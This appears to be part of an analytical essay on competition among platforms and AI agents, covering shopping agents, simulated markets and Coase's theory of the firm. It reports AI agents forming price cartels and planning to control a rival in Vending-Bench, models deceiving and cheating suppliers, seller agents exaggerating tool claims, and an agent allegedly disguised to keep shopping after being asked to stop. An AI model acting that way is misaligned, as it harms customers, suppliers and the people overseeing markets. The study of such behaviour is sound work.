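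### Competition between platforms

Some platform rules mainly protect the platform from its rivals. If a restaurant needs $14 from each meal, it has to charge $20 on an app that takes 30% of the price, but could charge $15.56 on a rival app that takes 10%. If the first app forbids lower prices elsewhere, the meal costs $20 on both, and the second app has little reason to keep its fee low because the low fee no longer attracts diners. The FTC accuses Amazon of punishing sellers who charge less on other sites, and the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from imposing such conditions.

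Exclusivity rules keep businesses off rival platforms. In 2021 Chinese authorities fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan and Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for pressing merchants to deal only with them. A newcomer can recruit restaurants more easily if they are free to use several apps, so the fines may have helped JD.com enter food delivery in 2025. If so, a rule against one way of competing helped make the subsidy war possible.

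But exclusivity can also help a newcomer. Robin Lee (2013), in *Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets*, modeled the American market for game consoles between 2000 and 2005, when Microsoft and Nintendo were challenging Sony's PlayStation 2. Lee estimated that without exclusive games, consumers would have been $1.5 billion better off. Sony would have been the only console maker to gain, because its challengers needed games that people couldn't play on a PlayStation.

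Interoperability rules require rival platforms to work together, so that people can switch without losing much. This makes it harder for a platform to keep customers it serves badly, but it doesn't necessarily spread customers more evenly across platforms. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users switched freely among AI models and learned which ones answered correctly. When the most accurate model, Qwen3, joined six others, concentration rose from 1,941 to 2,430 on a standard index that adds up the squares of the percentage market shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. With so few users, chance may have affected the result, and one would hope that users move to the best model.

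Businesses that can leave a platform also respond differently to its decisions. In *Competing with the platform* (2024), Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi studied Apple's 2017 release of a file-management app. Developers who sold only through Apple's store worked harder on their competing apps, while those who also sold through Google's store moved effort there.

The same freedom can weaken good rules. HEC Paris' *Digital Platforms Now Write Rules*, an article about Madhulika Kaul's research, reports that competition between platforms reduces compliance by encouraging people to get around the rules. If a platform barred an AI-run business from sending unsolicited invoices, the business could open on another platform within minutes. Platforms competing for such businesses might relax their rules one after another, as the towns in the tax model each kept taxes too low.

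### When AI agents do the buying

A platform's rules affect competition through customers' choices, and AI agents are starting to make those choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an AI agent. The businesses were Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent was supposed to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

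When the marketplace supplied the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents still contacted only a few businesses and tended to accept the first offer they received.

In a separate test, agents chose the first of three offers between 60% and 100% of the time. In the 60% case, they chose the third offer 13% of the time. At those rates, with 100 requests a day and $4 an order, a delivery firm would earn $187 more a day by always answering first than by always answering third. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to respond by investing in speed instead of better or cheaper service. The test couldn't check this forecast because the simulated businesses couldn't adapt.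 The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more likely to wait before choosing.

Stock exchanges make the forecast plausible. Most of them serve whoever arrives first, so trading firms have spent heavily to arrive a few millionths of a second sooner. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill (2022) estimated in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that such races cost investors about $5 billion a year worldwide. A marketplace for AI agents could avoid these races by holding all offers for a minute and then delivering them together in random order, but an owner who sold faster connections would have little reason to do so.

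In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured what else affects these agents' choices. They built a mock online shop and showed three AI models pages of eight products from real Amazon listings, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The table shows how each change would affect a product that an agent otherwise chose 10% of the time.

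| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The agents were less likely to choose an advertised product than an unadvertised one in the same position, but an advertisement could still pay for itself by moving the product to a better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it five times as likely to be chosen. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

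The "Overall Pick" label comes from the platform, so sellers facing AI buyers would have more reason to compete for the platform's favor. They would also have a strong reason to buy reviews. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, an extra tenth of a star offset a 67% increase in a seller's price.

The AI developer can also change the outcome. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official one, the model switched from favoring the bottom row in its selections to favoring the top. On a real site, that update would have shifted sales from some sellers to others without any change to the platform's rules.

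### Sellers who write for machines

Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the AI buyers, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points.

*E-GEO* (2025) points out that before publishing a listing, a seller can query a language model as a stand-in for the AI shopper and adjust the listing until the model picks it. *Agentic Share-of-Search* (2026) describes a system that helps sellers track and improve how their products fare in AI shopping answers. However, one seller's gain may come entirely from other sellers' losses. Allouah and colleagues changed only one listing at a time, so their results don't show what happens when several sellers adjust their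 listings at once.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) let every seller rewrite its tool's description. The tools were real software that collects data from Amazon or Instagram, ten for each site. The team first ran every tool on 360 questions per site to find out which questions each could answer. Then, in each of nineteen rounds, one AI agent per tool rewrote its description with the sole aim of getting the tool chosen more often. The buyers, also AI agents, saw only the descriptions. All tools cost the same.

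Tang and colleagues tried five AI models as sellers. None were told to exaggerate, but with all five, the descriptions came to claim things the tools mostly couldn't do. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still found tools that worked. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other's claims until the descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then took whichever tool came first in the list for 61% to 79% of the questions. Their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than picking at random.

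Prices were equal in every market, so the experiment can't show whether sellers would have exaggerated less if they could have offered discounts. It does show that a platform risks exaggeration by sellers if it fixes prices and doesn't check their claims.

Adding a one-sentence instruction asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned largely solved the problem with Gemini. But each seller's owner writes its instructions, and an owner whose rivals exaggerate may leave that sentence out. The platform is better placed to act because it can see how the tools perform. Tang and colleagues suggest that it publish their performance next to each description, which would leave sellers little to gain from false claims.

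### Who sets the rules for shopping agents

Technology and payment companies are competing over the standards for purchases by AI agents. In 2025 Google introduced one protocol for communication between agents and another for payments, in which a signed "mandate" authorizes the agent's purchase. More than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop the payment protocol. That September, OpenAI announced its own Agentic Commerce Protocol and a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. In January 2026 Google added a Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with retailers such as Walmart and Target.

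These protocols do different jobs, and a shop can support several of them, so no single protocol has to prevail. But a protocol's designers influence what a seller must disclose, who handles the customer's payment details and who learns what the customer bought. The companies behind the protocols compete over this influence at a level above the shops, which doesn't reduce competition among the shops themselves.

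In November 2025 Amazon took a similar dispute to court, suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and ignored requests to stop, and that the agent put customers' data at risk. Perplexity answered that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon wanted to keep people looking at its advertisements.

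Both sides have commercial motives. An agent that gives less weight to sponsored products threatens Amazon's advertising business, which is worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. Perplexity would gain influence over which sellers its customers buy from. Amazon has tested a feature, Buy for Me, in which its AI agent buys products for customers from other companies' websites.

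In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court paused the order later that month. If her reasoning prevails, the owner of a large marketplace will be able to decide which companies' AI agents may shop there, as it already decides who may sell.

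## What simulated markets and societies of AI agents show

Researchers can run a simulated market twice, once with an institution and once without, and compare the results, which they can't do with the history of Amazon or Kansas City. Most of these experiments test whether AI agents that are supposed to compete will instead cooperate at the customer's expense.

### High prices without an agreement

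AI agents in simulated markets often settle on high prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms could do so without communicating, and in 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found the same with language models. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) studied Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Its benchmark is the Nash price, which results when each firm produces the most profitable amount given what the others produce.

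Two identical firms, each run by GPT-4, decided in every round how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting their costs. They saw past prices, profits and total output, but not the formula behind them. In nine runs of 300 rounds, the average price toward the end ranged from 110% to over 180% of the Nash price. It sometimes exceeded 200%. (The paper's abstract says "200% above", which would be a tripling.)

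This market is a Tullock contest in another form. Customers spend a fixed total, say $100, regardless of output, so a firm that makes 30% of the goods receives $30. Two competing firms spend $50 of the $100 on production, as the formula for two rivals predicts. At 180% of the Nash price, customers get 44% fewer goods for the same money, and the firms spend only about $28 on production. The dissipation rate therefore falls from 50% to 28%. Holding back output is unusually tempting here because the firms lose no revenue by doing it, whereas in many real markets customers would spend less.

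Deshpande and Jacobson conclude that GPT-4's restraint was deliberate, not a failure to find the best quantity. GPT-4 found that quantity in all three runs against a rival that always made the Nash amount, and found it again against a program that kept adjusting to its choices. They also calculated that from any point in the runs, two firms that switched to best responses would reach the Nash outcome in about three rounds.

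The matches against predictable rivals support this better than the calculation does, because a best-response program has the market's formula and GPT-4 didn't. Neither check shows what would have happened to a firm that alone produced more. The models are also old, and the newer GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4 at finding the competitive quantities.

With five firms of different sizes, prices were only 12% to 32% above the Nash price. The four largest firms held back output. The smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its Nash amount and in some cases earned over twice its Nash profit. Deshpande and Jacobson then put a best-response program in charge of the two largest firms, which had 60% of the market. Prices fell almost to the Nash level, although the other three firms remained unconstrained. A layer with authority over a few large firms may therefore be enough to restore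 competition among all firms in the market, if it can calculate what a competitive firm would do.

The game could not show whether GPT-4's firms would restrain output and compete through investment instead, because it capped investment at the Nash level. Norwegian cement makers made a similar shift when they fixed their prices and then raced to build capacity. GPT-4's firms invested near the Nash level or somewhat below it.

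Evidence from real markets is less clear, though there have been accusations. California drivers have sued several petrol station operators for allegedly using an AI tool from the company Kalibrate to coordinate prices with local competitors (Tyson, *California drivers accuse gas station operators of using AI*, 2026). A tool shared by competitors gives them a link that the GPT-4 firms didn't have.

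### Cartels among vending machines

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several AI models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email and trade with each other, but each tries to finish with the most money. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel there that sold bottled water at $3, according to Futurism.

Later models behaved differently, with no steady trend. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing in a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports 4 of 12 for Opus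 4.8. With so few runs, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if the two models were equally inclined to collude.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The agent was trying to create an institutional layer that it would control.

By September the newest models had stopped colluding. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives each model's average final balance over six solo runs and four games against the other two:

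| Model | Alone | Against two rivals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

The three together finished with 22% less than they had made alone. Competition probably explains some of this, though four games is a small sample and the two versions of the test may differ in other ways.

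All three models cheated their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. This is weak evidence that rules against cartels move pressure sideways, from rivals to suppliers, because no new rule of that kind had come into force in the simulation.

### Adding an enforcer

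*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far because it compares the same market with and without an institution. Two AI-run firms sell the same two products, and each firm can make up to 100 units a round across the two. One firm makes product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other has the reverse costs. Each product's price starts at $100 and falls by 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms make.

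If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for $63.33, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper-to-make product and leaves the other to its rival, both prices rise to $70 and each firm earns $1,800 a round. An earlier study by Ryan Lin and colleagues found that language models often divided this market without exchanging messages.

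Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements:

- No governance. Each firm's instructions are to maximize its long-run profit.
- A written ban. The instructions also prohibit coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting supply, and warn that somebody may be monitoring.
- Enforced rules. A program watches the market and penalizes firms that seem to be colluding.

The enforced rules are written as a public graph. Each firm is in one of a few states, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the graph lists every permitted move between them. A detector checks for firms that change output together, firms whose output stays too similar, products that one firm dominates, and firms that concentrate on one product. A second program then applies the penalty set by the graph and records it in a permanent log. Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and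 then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. Firms that return to normal behavior can earn credits that reduce their fines.

In theory, collusion stops being worthwhile when the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the gain, even for firms that don't care about fair competition. In this market, dividing the products perfectly brings each firm an extra $356 a round. The lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, so it should deter a firm that expects to pay it at least 56% of the time.

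The study tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, making six pairings with 15 runs each per arrangement. Collusion scores ran from tier 0 (no evidence) to tier 4 (severe).

| | No governance | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
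| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. Grok-4 Fast's average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the ban, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so requiring rivals to use different models would not have prevented collusion in this market.

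This layer penalized firms for staying out of each other's markets, which pushed them back into competition. A parent company that tells its firms not to undercut each other had the opposite effect. Adding a layer can therefore increase competition among the firms below it when they have already learned to avoid each other.

This result took frequent enforcement. Over 90 runs, the enforcer issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in all but nine runs. The typical firm evidently complied only after being fined, or kept breaking the rules and paying the fines.

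The fines may not account for all of the improvement, either. Each round, the firms also received a notice with their current status, their rival's status and advice to "diversify across commodities". The written ban included no such notices. Testing a fourth arrangement, with the notices but no fines, would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

### What counted as collusion

The tiers measure how far each firm concentrates on one product and how far one firm dominates each product, compared with normal competition. They don't include prices or total output. That matters a great deal, as some possible outcomes in this market show:

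| Units each firm makes (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (perfect division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 36 and 24 | $70.00 | $1,560 | 0 |

The third outcome is realistic, because the firms in Lin and colleagues' study often settled at around 80 and 5. It counts as severe collusion, even though customers pay less and firms earn slightly less than they would under competition. Each firm also makes mostly what it can produce cheaply, which saves resources. Fining such firms until they diversify could leave everyone worse off.

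The reported profits don't show whether the ungoverned firms overcharged. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report a "profit excess" of 26.6 for these firms, which is the profit from a whole run divided by the two firms' competitive profit in a single round, minus 1. Runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so the ungoverned firms earned at most 11% more than competing firms would have. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or longer, they earned less. The study is good evidence that enforcement changes what each firm produces, but it is still unclear whether enforcement made the market better for customers.

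In the last row of the table, two firms that each make 36 and 24 units charge the full cartel price, earn more than they would by competing, and score zero. A pair could thus respond to the rules by switching from market division to restricting output together. This relocation would count as a complete success under the tiers, though the detector might flag the pair if their quantities were too similar or moved together. Total profit fell by 16% under the enforced rules, which suggests that most firms did not make this switch, but fines and suspensions also reduce profit.

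The two firms had even fewer ways to compete, since they couldn't advertise, sign contracts, improve their products or complain to the enforcer about each other. The enforcer was the only level above them, so competition could not move up to larger units. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that the market is narrow and that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds.

### Agents in groups

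Other simulations put agents into societies instead of markets. The best known is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double every month, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but they destroy the stock if they take much more. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of its runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and when their instructions told them to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

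Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. That would not be entirely reassuring, because agents that are good at limiting their catch may also be good at restricting the supply of goods in a market. The fishing agents and GPT-4's firms face a similar problem, in which each gains by producing more but all gain if everyone holds back.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a successor to GovSim, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose their institution. Agents could join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other, or a group without those powers, and then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Some ordinary models built lasting cooperation, while OpenAI's o1 reasoning models often relied on others to contribute. An owner can't assume that a more capable model will support its group's rules without being told to.

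*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, by Filippo Tonini and Lukas Galke, uses prisoner's dilemmas with rival groups, which neither of the earlier experiments had. Cooperation rose even on the first move, before an agent had seen how its partner would behave. But the agents had no resources to use against the other team, so we can't tell from these games whether the effort they saved within their teams went into competing harder against the other team.

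In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, an early 2026 paper, Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson had AI agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a limited resource, such as electricity or computing power. The system overloads if too many agents request a unit at once. The agents sorted themselves into what Mori and Johnson call aggressive, conservative and opportunistic tribes, and often did worse than they would have by flipping coins. More capable models caused more overloads.

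Copies of one model could share a scarce resource less well than agents that choose at random. Suppose ten agents each want one of five available units, and the system fails if more than five ask. If each agent flips a coin to decide whether to ask, the system fails in 38% of rounds. If all ten reason identically, either they all ask and the system fails, or none ask and the units go to waste. A parent company that assigned turns would solve this.

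The tribes are groups only in a loose sense, because their members behave alike but don't divide their winnings, punish each other or take orders from a leader. Two corporate groups competing for a power supply would do all three, so the paper is better evidence that AI agents can interfere with each other than that they form rival organizations.

### How far to trust the simulations

Almost all of these experiments have one level of competitors and at most one institution above them. Even Magentic Marketplace, with 300 businesses, had no corporate groups. An experiment with two firms and an enforcer can show whether competition between those firms rises or falls, but it can't show whether competition moves up a level, because that requires at least two larger units that can compete with each other.

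The same model also often runs every firm. Deshpande and Jacobson used GPT-4 for all five of their firms, which is useful because the difference in behavior between the large and small firms must then come from their situations. But readers can mistake one model's habits for general economic behavior. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues handle this better by using mixed pairs of models, although three small models from 2025 are still a narrow sample.

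Agents may also spend simulated money more freely than real money, which would be a problem because competitive spending is what we want to measure. Over half the simulated companies in CEO-Bench went bankrupt, while no business in MMM-Bench, which used real money, spent its whole budget. This comparison is weak evidence because the tasks and time limits were very different.

Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in agents' instructions could raise prices substantially. In *Institutional AI*, firms are instructed to explore widely and then "lock in" an allocation once they are confident it is the most profitable. That may encourage stable market division, because a firm that has locked in stops challenging its rival. An instruction to keep testing the other firm's market might have produced more competition without any institution.

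Results also go out of date quickly. A regulator who read about vending machine cartels in February would have been misinformed by September, and might be again after the next model release. Comparisons of the same models under different rules within one experiment will probably hold up longest.

### An experiment with two layers

The missing experiment would give the same firms no layer, one layer and two layers, and record everything they spend. It could use the delivery city. Twelve AI-run firms play a simple Tullock contest for $100 of profit per round. Their instruments include advertising and courier bonuses. The contest models then supply predictions for selfish and perfectly rational players:

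| Arrangement | Predicted total spending |
|---|---|
| Twelve independent firms | $92 |
| Three parents with no powers | $92 |
| Three parents that pay for the fight and can stop infighting | $67 |
| The same, plus a city cap that halves advertising, with no substitute | $33 |
| The same cap, with courier bonuses 75% as effective as advertising | $56 |
| The same cap, with courier bonuses equally effective | $67 |

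Including powerless parents tests whether wording alone affects the agents. If telling twelve agents that they belong to three groups changes their spending, then mentioning the groups causes some of the effect that researchers might otherwise attribute to the parents' authority.

The city cap is the second layer, and the last three rows test for sideways relocation, in this case from advertising to courier bonuses. The cap limits each parent to about $11 of advertising instead of $22. In the model, a parent spends nothing on bonuses if a dollar of bonuses wins no more than half as many customers as a dollar of advertising. Above that point it starts to switch to bonuses, and if they work as well as advertising, the cap achieves nothing. Researchers could vary the effectiveness of bonuses and see whether the AI agents switch at the predicted point. Agents that switch earlier would be more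 competitive than the theory assumes, and agents that never switch might be colluding.

To measure upward relocation, the researchers would have to separate spending against sister firms from spending against other groups, which is hard with advertising because an advertisement takes customers from both. Fights over the parent's budget are easier to isolate, because they consist mostly of messages, reports and the computing used to produce them. The firms also use real computing even when the dollars are imaginary. One set of runs could give each firm a fixed amount of computing, and another could let firms rent more at a constant price. Münster's model predicts upward relocation only in the first case. If the AI firms followed the same pattern, an owner could predict upward relocation from how it supplies computing.

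The researchers should also record what diners pay and how long they wait, so that they don't mistake a fall in discounts for a reduction in waste. They should repeat every arrangement with different models, mixtures of models and several versions of the instructions.

If total spending typically varies by $20 from one run to the next, the researchers would need about 40 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a $12.50 difference. The contest models predict a difference of that size when firms pay voluntarily for their group's fight. The larger differences in the table would take fewer runs to detect.

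A version with real firms and customers would be more convincing but would need a different design. The simulated firms must be free to fix prices, because price-fixing is one of the outcomes under study, but real firms with separate owners would break the law by doing so.

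## Whether AI makes coordination cheaper inside organizations or between them

Simulations fix the number and size of the firms in advance. In real markets owners decide both, partly by comparing the cost of running an activity themselves with the cost of buying it from someone else. If AI mainly cuts the cost of running things inside an organization, organizations will tend to grow, and competition will be between larger organizations. If it mainly cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders, firms can stay small and hire each other.

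### Coase's theory of the firm

Prices guide who does what in a market, but a worker inside a company changes departments because a manager says so. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why companies exist if prices can do this job. He answered that using a market has costs, because buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. An employee signs one contract and then follows instructions within agreed limits, which is especially useful when the employer can't predict what it will need. For example, a delivery firm that employs a courier for a year can give different instructions when it rains without renegotiating the contract.

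Coase also explained why one company doesn't run everything. As a company grows, each additional activity costs more to organize, and managers make more mistakes in using its resources. The company stops growing when organizing one more activity would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another company.

Suppose that buying any task from a supplier costs a delivery company $10 in searching, bargaining and checking. Managing the first task in-house costs 10 cents, the second 20 cents, and so on. The company then does 100 tasks itself and buys the rest. AI could change both costs:

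| Effect of AI | Cost of buying a task | Added management cost per further task | Tasks done in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | 10 cents | 100 |
| Halves both costs | $5 | 5 cents | 100 |
| Cuts buying costs by 80%, management costs by half | $2 | 5 cents | 40 |
| Cuts buying costs by half, management costs by 80% | $5 | 2 cents | 250 |

Coase made the same point in a footnote, writing that the telephone would make firms smaller if it helped buyers and sellers more than it helped managers.

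A company can grow in this sense without reducing the number of its rivals. A delivery firm that starts writing its own software gets bigger, but the city has as many delivery firms as before. Competition moves up a level only when one owner takes over several of those firms. Coase called the first kind of growth integration and the second combination, and AI could affect them differently.

### The case for larger organizations

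*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), argues that many industries would be more efficient with larger companies, but that the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to agree on something, and a hundred form 4,950. Wei Dai attributes much of this cost to people wanting different things, so that they hide information, protect their own positions and need supervision. Those costs would almost disappear if every worker were an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, and tried to do what the chief executive wanted.

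Wei Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy. Some countries might therefore nationalize all their productive resources and put one AGI in charge, to outcompete countries that didn't. Competition would then move up from firms to states.

Patel's argument in *What fully automated firms will look like* is more about knowledge. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about the company mainly from summaries and meetings. An AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself and then absorb what each copy had learned. This would weaken both limits on company growth in Coase's theory, since the AI could organize more activities and would make fewer mistakes through ignorance.

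But Patel also expects a worse conflict between shareholders and AI managers. The managers would know almost everything about the company, while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Investors who couldn't tell whether the managers were serving them might prefer smaller companies they could understand.

Company size could change suddenly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which companies merge or split depending on what it costs to keep different skills in one company. In the model, as AI lowers that cost and the same skills become useful in more markets, the economy switches abruptly from many specialized companies to a few large ones that operate across industries. The large companies wouldn't necessarily be monopolies, because five companies that each sold groceries, insurance and food delivery could still compete fiercely in all three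 markets.

### The case for smaller ones

The costs Coase identified are largely the cost of human time. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on AI agents in markets, points out that agents could very cheaply find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that suppliers keep them. An agent can request quotes from a hundred suppliers and negotiate with them all at once. It can also start early, for example by haggling in January 2026 over a summer rental for 2027. The chapter predicts that what companies make and what they buy will change a lot, but not that companies will become smaller.

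Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict smaller companies, at least in fields where knowledge changes quickly. Twelve specialists need 66 connections to link all their systems directly to each other, but only twelve, one each, if they share a protocol. Customers can then assemble a service from many small suppliers, who spread the cost of keeping up with their field over many buyers. Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that sells infrastructure for this kind of business.

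Somebody still has to check the result, which gets harder when a task passes through several suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek's argument holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. A shared protocol would save as many connections among twelve departments of one company as among twelve separate companies, so the protocol alone doesn't favor small firms.

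Secrecy is another reason to keep work in-house, because a supplier may learn a company's methods and use them elsewhere. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest that very capable AI might work out those methods anyway, in which case a company would lose less by outsourcing. Accountability still favors keeping work in-house. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that a company that uses an AI system's output may have to defend it when another company holds the evidence it needs. If a delivery goes to the wrong address and a customer with an allergy eats the wrong meal, one integrated company is easier to hold responsible than a chain of six companies.

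Lowering transaction costs can also create new costs. Shahidi and colleagues note that when AI makes job applications almost effortless, employers receive far more of them and have to spend more on screening. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare when buyers have better shopping agents. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't.

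### Agreements between programs

Better contracts still need to be enforced. AI agents may be able to solve part of this problem by reading each other's code before they act. Hadfield and Koh trace the idea to the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 called the result a program equilibrium.

Suppose two delivery firms could lend each other couriers on a busy evening. If both lend, each earns $3,000, and if neither does, each earns $1,000. If only one lends, it earns nothing and the other earns $4,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns $1,000 more by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse if they meet only once.

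Now suppose each firm lets a program decide, and each program can read the other's code. Both firms could use a program that lends if the other program is identical to itself and refuses otherwise, in which case both lend. If one firm rewrites its program to cheat, the programs no longer match, so the other firm refuses to lend and the cheating firm earns at most $1,000. Neither firm can gain by switching programs, so they can cooperate without a court, a parent company or future dealings.

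The example depends on strict conditions. Two programs that always refuse to cooperate are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The test for identical code would reject a cooperative program that had one extra space, and researchers are studying agents that predict each other's behavior instead. Each firm must also know that the code it reads is the code that will run, and inspectors of an AI treaty would face the same problem. Language models add another difficulty, because nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do.

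The same method could support a cartel. Two programs could each charge $14 for a delivery if the other's code matches, and $10 if it doesn't. The firms would stay small and separately owned, but they would compete less, with no added competition elsewhere, and their customers would pay more. Like other price agreements between separate owners, this would probably be illegal, so the legal uses of such programs are mostly between firms that aren't direct rivals.

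### Agreeing on which agreement

Two firms that are honest with each other and want to cooperate can still fail to do so if they prefer different deals. Suppose two delivery companies want to share one courier hub. A hub in the north would be worth $3 million a year to the first company and $1 million to the second, and a hub in the south would be worth the reverse. If they commit to different places, neither gains anything.

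Each company would rather give way than have no hub, but has reason to hold out if it expects the other to give way. In one equilibrium, each insists on its favorite site three quarters of the time. They then fail to agree 62.5% of the time, and each earns $750,000 on average, below the $1 million it would receive at the site it likes less.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that even superintelligent agents could fail in this way. A coin toss would give each company $2 million on average, but a company that expects to win by holding out won't accept even odds, so the two would have to bargain over the odds. They could also disagree about what is fair. If the northern hub were worth $5 million to one company and $1 million to the other, and the southern hub $2 million to each, a system that favored the largest total would choose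 north and one that favored equal shares would choose south. Greater intelligence would help each system see the problem, but it wouldn't settle which rule to use.

The example leaves out some things that help companies coordinate in practice. If one company commits first and the other can see it, the second should follow. One could also pay the other to accept its choice, though they would have to agree on the payment. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks agreement is easier when the parties don't yet know which outcome will favor them, so the two companies might do better to choose a rule before they look at any sites.

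There is a little evidence that this kind of problem is harder for AI than the prisoner's dilemma. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study by Elif Akata and colleagues in which language models cooperated in repeated prisoner's dilemmas but not in Battle of the Sexes, a game with the same structure as the hub example. Newer models may do better.

A parent company could choose a site without bargaining, which is an advantage of coordinating inside one organization. But the owners first have to agree on the terms of the merger, including each owner's share. This replaces many bargains with one large bargain, which can fail for the same reasons.

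### Do copies work for the same goal?

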